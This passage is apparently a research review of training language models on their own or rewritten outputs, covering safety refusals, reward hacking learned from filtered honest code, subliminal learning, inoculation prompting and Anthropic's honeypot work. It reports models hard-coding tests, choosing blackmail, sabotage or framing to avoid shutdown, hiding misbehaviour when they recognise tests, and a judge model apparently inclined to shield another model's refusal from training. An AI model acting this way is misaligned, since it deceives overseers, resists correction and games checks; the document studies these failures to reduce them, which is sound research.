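DirectRefusal comes closest to teaching little more than an opening phrase. After training on it, Qwen3-8B refused more than a third of the harmless requests but still answered about a quarter of the harmful ones. Training on the student's own reasoning avoided most of these errors and gave the best combined safety score in six of the seven models tested, though STAR-1 made R1-Distill-8B safer at some cost to its reasoning. Training on outside text didn't always reduce reasoning scores, as the Qwen3 column shows.

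These methods differ in their prompts and filtering as well as in who wrote the text. Lee and colleagues removed some of those differences by swapping data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote refusals under the same kind of instruction, and each trained on the other's. R1-Distill's combined safety score improved by 14.3 points after training on Qwen's text, compared with 8.0 points after training on its own in the main experiment. But both models lost reasoning ability after training on the other's text, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. De la Fuente and Conmy saw a similar pattern with outside rewrites.

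Lee and colleagues explain the loss with an identity. Let p be the student's distribution over answers to a request, α the share of its answers that the safety filter accepts, and p⁺ the student's distribution restricted to the accepted answers. For any other source r whose answers all pass the filter,

D_KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + D_KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term is how far the student must move to be safe at all, and it's the same for every rewriting. If only 1% of the student's answers are safe, this distance is 4.6 nats for the whole answer. The second term is the extra distance added by writing differently from the student, and for a long answer it can be much larger. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity on the training text was 1.55 for its own safety reasoning and 7.35 for STAR-1's, a gap of about 1.6 nats per token. Over 200 tokens that adds up to roughly 300 nats, though part of the gap reflects how varied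 each set of text is. The theory measures how far the training target is from the student, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this distance doesn't by itself determine performance.

The reasoning in the refusals seems to produce some of the safety behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the refusals but left it in the harmless answers, R1-Distill-8B's average rate of safety errors rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. For the smallest Qwen model, the rate fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, so longer reasoning isn't always better for safety.

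### Where the decision to refuse comes from

Training a student on its own safe answers helps little if those answers cover only requests it already handles well. Lee and colleagues tested this by sampling without the instruction to refuse and keeping a request only if all five of the student's answers to it were safe. A request that the student refuses half the time has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of being kept. Qwen3-8B's average rate of safety errors was 19.6% before training and 21.3% after training on this data, compared with 4.5% after training on data sampled with the instruction. GR-SAP's unsafe answers were worth rewriting for the same reason, since they came from requests the model did not already handle well.

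Even with an instruction, the method depends on how well that instruction works. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They trained students using three of them, with success rates between 9% and 78%, and scored the students' own samples against the instructed model's predictions. In all three models tested, the more effective the instruction, the safer the student, though three instructions are a small sample.

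Mistral had only a weak tendency to refuse before fine-tuning, when it answered 37% of Fang and colleagues' harmful requests harmfully. After training that included its own rewritten refusals, the rate was about 14%. But Mistral could already refuse when told to before this training. Lee and colleagues caution that their method may fail on base models with no safety training. Consistency training has a similar limit. If the student responds harmfully to the plain request, the training makes it more consistently harmful, so Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the student had refused.

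Learning which requests to refuse is harder than writing a refusal. The base models could already complete a refusal from a few supplied words. In "self-generated" data, the student writes the refusals, but much of the judgement about when to refuse comes from the developers' labels. In ThinkSafe, dataset labels determine which requests come with the instruction to refuse. In GR-SAP, a classifier picks out the answers that need rewriting.

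Refusing requests in broad categories such as weapons or violence may take little new judgement, because most chat models have already been trained on them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) adapts ThinkSafe to a narrower problem, where a model must refuse some requests on a topic and answer others. An instruction to refuse would produce much the same text on either side of that boundary, so the student has to learn the boundary from which requests the developers pair with refusals and which they pair with ordinary answers.

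## Clean answers generated under an instruction to cheat

ThinkSafe sampled safe answers under an instruction to refuse, then trained the student on them without the instruction. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) did the same with an instruction to cheat on coding problems, keeping only the responses whose final answers were honest. Yet the trained model cheated more often than before.

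### Filtering the answers and removing the prompt

The student, GPT-4o-mini, was asked to write short Python functions. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct function would fail that test, so the model could pass them all only by writing code that treated the wrong test as a special case. The system prompt told it to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution" and said that otherwise it would get no reward. A second model judged that 28% of the answers written under this prompt were special-cased to at least one test.

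The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, picked an honest one where they could, filtered the set again and inspected it by hand. This left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the student on these with the system prompt removed and another with the prompt kept. They then tested both on new problems of the same kind, with and without the prompt. The students wrote all the reasoning and code themselves, so this tested their own generations.

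The copy trained with the prompt in place hacked less than before training, as one would expect from training on its own good answers, but the copy trained with the prompt removed hacked significantly more. Training on answers that were all hacks, again with the prompt removed, raised the rate further.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. After training without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which had started with high rates, hacked less. All three hacked more than they did after training on the same answers with the prompt in place.

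### Correct code after reasoning about the tests

The filter checked only the final code, but the training text also included the model's reasoning. Two published examples passed the filter even though their reasoning included plans or options for satisfying incorrect tests. In the first, the task is to return the smallest of three integers, and a test expects 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning includes the option of adding a condition "to work around the incorrect expectations if required", but the plan is to write the correct logic first, and the final code returns the true minimum. In the second, the reasoning ends with a plan to return the first argument in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the final code doesn't do this.

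Most of the reasoning was less suspicious than this. A model that read the traces found that 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included the observation that a test case was incorrect. The researchers also published ten randomly chosen traces and called two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

A little algebra shows how such data could increase hacking. Let r be the reasoning and a the final answer, let q be the distribution of the filtered training text, and let p_θ be the student without the special prompt. SFT reduces the divergence D_KL(q ‖ p_θ), which splits into

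D_KL(q(r) ‖ p_θ(r)) + E_{r∼q} D_KL(q(a | r) ‖ p_θ(a | r)).

Reducing the left-hand term teaches the student to reason as it did under the instruction to cheat, while reducing the right-hand term teaches it to write honest code after that reasoning. The filter made the answers in q(a | r) honest but left most of the instruction's effect on the reasoning, q(r).

A student that matched q exactly would never hack, because q contains no hacks. Hacking can rise only while the student has learned the reasoning faster than the honest ending. This is plausible with 146 examples in which the reasoning is much longer than the decision it leads to. For both hypothetical students in the table, training halves the chance of a hack after either kind of reasoning. Afterwards, 32% of their reasoning is aimed at passing the tests.

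| Student | Reasons about passing tests | Hacks after such reasoning | Hacks after other reasoning | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely hacks, before | 5% | 40% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Rarely hacks, after | 32% | 20% | 1% | 7.1% |
| Often hacks, before | 70% | 80% | 10% | 59.0% |
| Often hacks, after | 32% | 40% | 5% | 16.2% |

The same data nearly doubles one student's rate and cuts the other's by more than two thirds. A commenter on the post proposed much the same explanation for the GPT-4.1 results, suggesting that a model that already reasons about hacking has little to learn from the reasoning and more to learn from the honest endings. The commenter also guessed that much longer training would push GPT-4o-mini's rate below where it started. That should happen if the student keeps fitting the same text, and it would be easy to check.

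Turner reads the result as support for a view he has held since 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and doesn't simply select for good outcomes. Another commenter pointed out that this combines two claims. The first is that training on a line of reasoning makes the student write that reasoning more often, which the experiment supports. The second is that training also strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text. This is less clear, because gradient updates make the same tokens more likely and could do so by strengthening a different computation. The experiment doesn't separate the two claims, and the first is enough to explain the results.

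### Doubts about the data and the comparisons

One commenter doubted that the training data was free of hacks, because an LLM judge had been used to label answers as honest. Even a few missed hacks could matter among 146 examples. Azarbal replied that the small dataset had helped, because she could read a large share of it. She had searched the reasoning for words like "incorrect" and "test", found two or three special-cased answers that the judge had missed, and removed them. The researchers had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the student picks one of two programs and no judge is needed. This seems to address the worry about labels well, but it does less to address the small size of the dataset or the reliance on one kind of coding task for all the evidence.

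Another objection was that filtering might change the mix of problems in the data. If the model nearly always hacks when hacking is easy, a filter would remove those problems, and the remaining traces would come from problems where the model mentions hacking but has no good way to do it. Azarbal replied that sampling ten answers per problem had mostly prevented this. Even on a problem where the model hacks 90% of the time, the chance of at least one honest answer in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

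The post correctly describes the training and test problems as coming from exactly the same distribution. One commenter noted that there is still a shift, because the researchers removed hacked answers in training but couldn't do so at test time.

The most useful missing experiment is training on the code alone, without the reasoning. If the reasoning causes the effect, this should remove most of the extra hacking, as several commenters predicted. Azarbal agreed that this test, and another in which someone rewrites the reasoning, would be very valuable. She also considered selecting traces that don't mention the tests. If that halved the mentions, she expected the effect to shrink by about 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models. The smaller figure for GPT-4o-mini implies that she thought something besides visible reasoning contributed to the effect in that model.

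The post's most quotable result is that training on honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as "training normally on 100% hacks". In the normal training, the prompt asking for hacks stayed in place. A commenter objected that nobody who wanted a model to hack would train it that way, because the model can learn just to follow the system prompt. I think most readers would agree with the objection as it applies to the sentence's wording.

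The baseline was unusually mild because it kept the prompt telling the model to cheat, which is how inoculation prompting limits what a student learns from bad examples. Hacked answers with the prompt removed are the fairer comparison, and students trained on them hacked more than students trained on the honest answers.

### Number sequences and shared starting weights

The extra effect in GPT-4o-mini may come from *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. As *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment, a system prompt told the teacher that it loved owls, and the teacher then continued lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the lists. The student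 named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

The effect appears most reliably when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Here is a version for squared error. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step d, so that its weights are θ₀ + d. The student now trains to match the teacher's output on some input x, which can be anything. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on x with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's output differs from the student's by Jd, and a gradient step of size η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The component of that movement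 along d is proportional to

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

So the student moves toward the teacher, or at worst at a right angle to that direction, even if x has nothing to do with the trait. Since the step d lowered the loss for the trait, the student's step can't raise that loss to first order. If the student starts from other weights, its derivatives form a different matrix and its output differs from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons, so the product can have either sign.

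The guarantee covers only the student's first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, and it weakens once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence from a small network that classifies handwritten digits that the alignment can last through a longer run. For language models, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that the trait grows over many steps if the accumulated push toward it exceeds the size of everything else that moved it. This is a sound way to account for a finished run, but it can't predict whether a new one will meet the condition.

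None of this applies directly to GPT-4o-mini's honest code, because the teacher and student had identical weights and differed only in their prompts, so d is zero. The same was true of the owl-loving teachers and their students. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more relevant account, which traces the transfer to a single direction in the model's activations. On this view, the teacher's prompt shifts its activations, and the student learns to make a similar shift without the prompt.

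Azarbal and colleagues used the shared-weights condition to test how much of their effect was subliminal. If all of it were, GPT-4o-mini's answers shouldn't have affected models with other starting weights. They did, so visible reasoning about tests probably explains part of the result. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, which could be because part of it was subliminal or because the text was closest to what that model would write anyway. The test also assumes that the other OpenAI models start from different weights, which outsiders can't confirm.

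Other work suggests that the subliminal part is probably small, or at least unreliable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained open models on 10,000 number sequences per dataset and varied the rank of LoRA's added matrices, which limits how complex a change those matrices can make. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

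The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Azarbal and colleagues trained and tested their student under matching prompts, which favours the effect, but they used 146 examples rather than 10,000. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't tell whether its settings favour the effect.

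### Whether paraphrasing removes the signal

If a hidden signal sits in a teacher's exact choice of tokens, rewriting the text ought to destroy it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites results of this kind: shuffling the numbers within a response removed the signal, and so did paraphrasing, in work by Schrodi and colleagues. (Gisler and colleagues describe the same work a little differently, as showing that transmission fell when the student's task prompts were paraphrases of the teacher's.)

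Gisler and colleagues had the biased model write the paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it reword sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes and software updates, under strict instructions to preserve the meaning. A judge discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or below out of 1 for fidelity, and a keyword filter removed animal words. A second judge rejected only about 2% of what remained. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases by a teacher model with no system prompt.

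| Teacher's favourite animal | Preference compared with the neutral teacher's student |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) |
| Elephant | +2.6 points |
| Wolf | +2.1 points |

The effect persisted even when the sentences insulted the animal. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's rewordings of insults to dolphins liked dolphins 18.1 points more than the control students did, and the corresponding difference for eagles was 12.8 points. Neutral rewordings of the same insults didn't raise either preference, so repeated mention of the animals wasn't the cause.

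The effect was large for only two of the five animals, and the study used one small model as both teacher and student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* replicated the finding with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B, using paraphrases of the Alpaca data. These results are compatible with those in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, because a neutral rewriter can remove a biased writer's token choices, while a biased rewriter adds its own to unbiased text. When transcripts are cleaned, the rewriter's prompt therefore matters even if every rewrite is faithful, at least when the rewriter and the student share a base model.

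This also suggests how to find out why training on the coding data increased hacking. A model from another family, not instructed to cheat, could reword GPT-4o-mini's reasoning while keeping every statement about the tests. If training on the reworded version still increased hacking, the visible content would be responsible. Training on the original code without any reasoning would isolate the effect of the answers.

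### Reversing the contrast between prompts

In these experiments, training moves the student's behaviour under the training prompt toward its behaviour under the sampling prompt. A developer who wants less hacking can therefore reverse the setup by sampling under an instruction not to hack and training under a neutral prompt, or even one that invites hacking. Developers could also sample under a prompt that elicits ethical reasoning.

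Most of the evidence that this works comes from other behaviours. Irpan and colleagues' consistency training and ThinkSafe both use this contrast and made most students behave better, but neither study measured hacking in code. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is closer in purpose. It labels training prompts with a description of how the answer will be evaluated, so that a student trained partly on weak feedback might still behave well when the label describes stronger oversight. Its two experiments are deliberately small and show only that such labels can shift behaviour.

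The coding result is one reason to be cautious about the reversed contrast. An instruction not to special-case the tests may also lead the model to discuss special-casing in its reasoning. The training data could then include the idea along with the refusal to act on it, so a developer would need to check the reasoning for it as well as count the hacks.

### Inoculation by asking for the bad behaviour

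The instruction used in inoculation prompting makes the bad behaviour fairly likely from the start, so the bad examples have less effect on how the student behaves once the developers remove the instruction.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives the clearest positive result on hacking. The model solves an arithmetic puzzle and can cheat by altering the file that checks its solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time during reinforcement learning with an added line that pointed to the loophole, but almost never cheated without the line. In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of several remedies for reward hacking, inoculation gave modest protection, somewhat reduced coding performance and varied a good deal between runs. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detected worked better than screening them out, although inaccurate monitors made the penalties harmful. Because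 the benchmark repeated its runs with different random seeds, developers should probably expect something closer to its weaker result.

Inoculation prompting also reduces harmful behaviour other than hacking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares it with using documents to teach the model about the bad behaviour before fine-tuning. Teaching with documents reduced risky advice by 31.5 points on average and misalignment on other tests by 20.25 points, but ordinary inoculation prompting did better.

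These scores come from tests without the inoculation prompt, and the behaviour can return when a similar prompt is used. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models whose fine-tuning had led them to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt asked for the answer that a well-known 20th-century person might have given to a personal question. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored, and at high rates with close paraphrases of it. Misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2% without a system prompt but reached 13% under some of the test prompts. In models inoculated with a different prompt, even an instruction to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character increased misalignment.

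That last case shows that a prompt's wording doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead compares the model's internal state just before it answers a new prompt with its average state on the inoculated training examples. In two Qwen2.5 models, the similarity between the two states helped predict which prompts would bring the bad behaviour back. Developers with access to a model's activations could use this measure to choose prompts for testing.

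*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to make the behaviour harder to trigger by replacing the written instruction with a learned token that no user can type. Models were trained with this token on Python solutions hard-coded to pass their tests. Qwen and OLMo models then hard-coded far less often than after inoculation with ordinary words. Gemma hard-coded almost every time it was asked to, even before training, and no method helped. Typed descriptions of hard-coding still triggered it in Qwen and Gemma. On a task that measured agreement with wrong answers, the new token did worse than ordinary words.

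*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair that samples an inoculated model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt is present. This should keep the prompt from triggering misbehaviour, but a wording that the training didn't include could still trigger it.

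## Anthropic's rewritten responses to ethical dilemmas

Anthropic sampled responses using a prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, then trained Claude on those responses without the prompt. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that this training almost eliminated blackmail and sabotage by Claude Sonnet 4 in test scenarios. A much smaller dataset, in which Claude rewrote its own advice to users, worked about as well. The researchers conclude that a model can learn more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of the conduct alone.

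### Honeypot evaluations

A honeypot evaluation puts an agent in a fictional situation where it can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In the best-known one, a company's AI agent whose goal is to serve American interests reads emails showing that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The agent can threaten to expose him or let the shutdown go ahead. In two other evaluations, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

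In Anthropic's first results, published in 2025, models from many developers sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter page about the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their training on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three evaluations. Anthropic had pretrained this model before publishing the scenarios, so the model couldn't have recognised them from its pretraining data.

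The student writes its own reasoning and chooses its own action, but the emails supply the dilemma. The evaluations are therefore closer to own-generation tests than to supplied-state tests, though they don't show how a model would behave in trouble caused by its own earlier actions.

### Two ways to sample good conduct

The researchers first tried filtering. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the evaluations, sampled responses, and used a model to select about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation. SFT on this data, about 30 million tokens, reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the assistant making the right decision in a situation much like the test. Filtering with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well. The researchers think that this model, like Claude,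 was a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

The researchers then sampled responses with an added instruction in the system prompt, again kept only the well-behaved ones, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves final decisions to humans. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens instead of 29 million, the rate was about 1%.

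On its shorter page, Anthropic attributes the 3% result to "rewriting the responses" to include deliberation about values and ethics. The technical post shows that the method was context distillation, which ThinkSafe also used for refusals. Claude wrote each response from scratch under the longer prompt, and nobody edited it afterwards. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a rewriter corrects an existing transcript. Unlike these responses, an edited transcript contains the rewriter's hindsight and a join between two writers' text.

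Kutasov and colleagues published an example from each set. In the example written without the instruction, an assistant that inspects fishing vessels writes at length about a rival system's safety failures and what would happen if the rival replaced it, then declines to sabotage the rival. In the example written with the instruction, another assistant considers whether to falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, then plans to document the situation and challenge the unfair performance measure through proper channels.

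Both examples pass a filter that checks only for misconduct. But the first also teaches the student to dwell on its goals and on the threat from a rival, as the models that chose blackmail tended to do. This may be another case of bad reasoning behind clean answers, as in the coding experiment. If so, the added instruction could have helped partly by removing this reasoning, not only by adding ethical reasoning.

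In the post's appendix, the researchers also report that misalignment fell further when they trained the model on very well-behaved responses placed after a prompt instructing it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This result supports the reversed contrast discussed for reward hacking, in which the training prompt encourages the behaviour that developers want to remove.

### Rewriting advice to users

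Training on scenarios so close to the evaluation has an obvious drawback, since the student may learn only how to behave in that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a "difficult advice" dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The procedure has six steps:

1. Claude reads its constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and behave, and picks out principles relevant to the behaviour that worries the researchers.
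2. For each principle, Claude invents scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafts a system prompt and a message from the user.
4. Claude reviews the draft and makes it more realistic, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
5. Claude answers under an added instruction that includes a relevant part of the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole exchange alongside that part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to follow it more closely.

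In one example, a security architect for a power grid says that ransomware attacks are moving faster than staff can approve a response. The architect asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without approval. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks why an automated response in 2019 cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the defences that are easy to reverse and having people approve the riskier ones.

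The table gives the average misalignment rate on the three honeypot evaluations after training on each dataset.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good conduct (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, sampled with the best instruction (29M tokens) | about 3% |
| Honeypots, same method with more data (85M tokens) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps (3M tokens) | about 1% |
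| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest honeypot dataset, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. Nearly all of its benefit depended on the final step, in which Claude rewrote the answers. Without that step the rate was 19%, only slightly below the rate before training, even though Claude had written the answers under an instruction to follow the constitution. The same method, context distillation, had worked well on the honeypot scenarios without a rewrite.

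This is rewriting in the ordinary sense, but the rewriter was unusually close to the student. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data, and the researchers trained either that model or its base model. Although the rewritten answers were off-policy, they didn't come from an unrelated model, so their style was less likely to damage the student's reasoning. The result doesn't show whether rewrites of Claude's advice by GPT-5.5 or a human expert would have the same effect.

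Claude also did more than remove faults. In step 6 it was asked to make the whole answer fit the constitution better, so it could correct bad advice, add considerations or explain its reasons more fully. Removing the entire step shows that the changes mattered, but it doesn't show which ones were responsible.

Still, the transfer from advice to action is good evidence that training on rewritten text can change behaviour. The student wrote advice to users during training, but the evaluations scored what it did when working alone with tools, where copying a thoughtful tone wouldn't by itself stop it from sending a threat.

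However, the two settings are less independent than their formats suggest. When generating the advice data, the researchers told Claude they were worried about models taking extreme action to advance their own interests, which is what the honeypots measure. They also compared many versions of their datasets on these evaluations, and this selection may make 1% an optimistic estimate of how the model would do on new honeypots.

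### Behaviour far from the training scenarios

To test more distant situations, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct. Training on the honeypot scenarios didn't reduce misaligned behaviour on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour of the models compared.

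Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. In the system card for Opus 4.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic says that it never trained Opus 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots and instead used requests from users facing ethical dilemmas. The comparison suggests that this advice data helped, but Opus 4.5 also had other changes to its safety training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the data.

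Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was low partly because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that, on the honeypots, internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content grew stronger between early and late post-training. Suppressing such signals made the model misbehave more, though still no more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

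Replacing honeypots with advice didn't solve this problem. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test less often, but the fully trained model did so about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects that training the model to consider the motives behind a prompt also made it more likely to treat a prompt as a test. The same habit could explain part of the improvement from the advice data in the experiments with Sonnet 4.

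Suppressing Opus 4.5's awareness of evaluations had only a small effect, however. Its rates of research sabotage and framing didn't change, and blackmail rose slightly. Recognising the test therefore probably explains less of Opus 4.5's good behaviour than of Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic no longer uses these evaluations as its main evidence about agentic misalignment, because both models so often recognise them as tests.

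A perfect score on the original blackmail test is now weak evidence about which training method works best. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved one, but it trained Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on a replication of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. None of them chose blackmail or espionage, although a length limit cut off some responses before they reached an explicit refusal. The paper's explanation, that the scenarios have been public long enough for developers to train against them, is plausible, although there were only three runs per condition.

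### Constitutional documents and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's misconduct came mainly from gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model continued the text as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

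To change the model's expectations, Anthropic trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the documents weren't formatted as conversations with an assistant. This shows that a model's behaviour can improve without the model copying the style of example answers, although 19% is still well above the rates with the best chat datasets.

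The researchers also tested whether better initial behaviour persists through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had ordinary SFT only. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, then each on a different dataset: the same ordinary data, high-quality harmlessness data, or answers about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that targeted harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned.

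None of these versions had the harmlessness data without the documents, so the experiment can't show how well the effect of rewritten answers alone lasts. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve. They say that their methods may not stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution using synthetic documents, context distillation and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this second stage, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model, which went through only the second stage. By 120 steps the rates were about equal.

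Training on the constitution did change how the models reasoned. The constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, their argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". A model can evidently keep the habit of reasoning about its principles while learning to argue that they don't apply.

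Some good behaviour also survived outside the tasks that the new rewards covered. After training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the constitution-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks. But on short written tasks with exploitable grading, they still cheated only about half as often as the original model.

### Whether reasons matter more than actions

The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation comes from comparing the two honeypot datasets. Neither contained the misconduct that the filter screened for, but one reduced misalignment to 15% and the other to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

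The actions weren't identical, though. An assistant can avoid sabotage by ignoring the opportunity, or it can report the conflict, object to the decision and leave that decision to a human. The best instruction called for the second kind of conduct as well as careful thought, so part of its advantage could come from showing the student better actions.

The two datasets may also have covered different scenarios, because fewer responses to the hardest ones would pass the filter without the instruction. Lee and colleagues' refusal experiments suggest that losing hard cases matters. To correct for this difference, the researchers would need to match the scenarios as well as the number of transcripts.

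Even if the written reasoning caused the improvement, the student may not have understood the reasons in any deep sense, because what it writes affects which action it chooses next. One published response from a model trained on the advice data considers five options, rejects blackmail as a violation of its values, and accepts the shutdown. After writing that argument, the model is unlikely to write a blackmail email. This kind of deliberation is still useful in practice, but the benefit might shrink when a model has to act before writing anything, which would be easy to test.

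Khursheed and colleagues compared reasons with bare rules more directly. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from a commitment to American interests. When asked about their choices, the models trained with reasons gave the reasons they had learned, but they behaved about the same as the model trained on bare rules, both before and after the opposing rewards.

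This result weakens the general claim but doesn't refute it. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model, once per constitution. American interests are also a strange reason to be honest, and a more natural explanation might have helped more. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules to excuse breaking them.

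*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) provides evidence that demonstrations still matter. The researchers trained models on documents about a fictional charter for choosing ships' crews, then on examples of the task. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. Training on the documents raised one model's adherence to those two rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two rules with general descriptions.

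Their other main experiment shows that a model's stated values can reveal little about its behaviour. A model trained on examples that fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. Changing 2% of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%. Yet in conversation, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often.

Kutasov and colleagues recommend combining principles with demonstrations, and the evidence supports that advice better than it supports ranking one above the other. A cleaner test would use the same scenarios and decisions in every dataset. One student model would train on the full reasons, another on the decisions alone, and a third on equally long deliberation that doesn't support the decision. Since Anthropic chose the training data, the target behaviour and the evaluations, it would help if researchers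 elsewhere designed the tests.

### Failures found in summer 2026

Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every production model since Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, looked for new failures in those models and in models from other developers. They used an AI auditor to run simulated deployments and revised the scenarios when they found something interesting. This made them more likely to find failures in the models they worked with most, so the rates can't be used to rank developers fairly.

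The clearest new failure in Claude models concerned grading. A Claude judge read a transcript in which another Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, such as one to run an experiment meant to distress AI models. The judge had to decide whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was "non-compliant". But according to the prompt, transcripts with this label would be used as negative examples in training, which would discourage such refusals.

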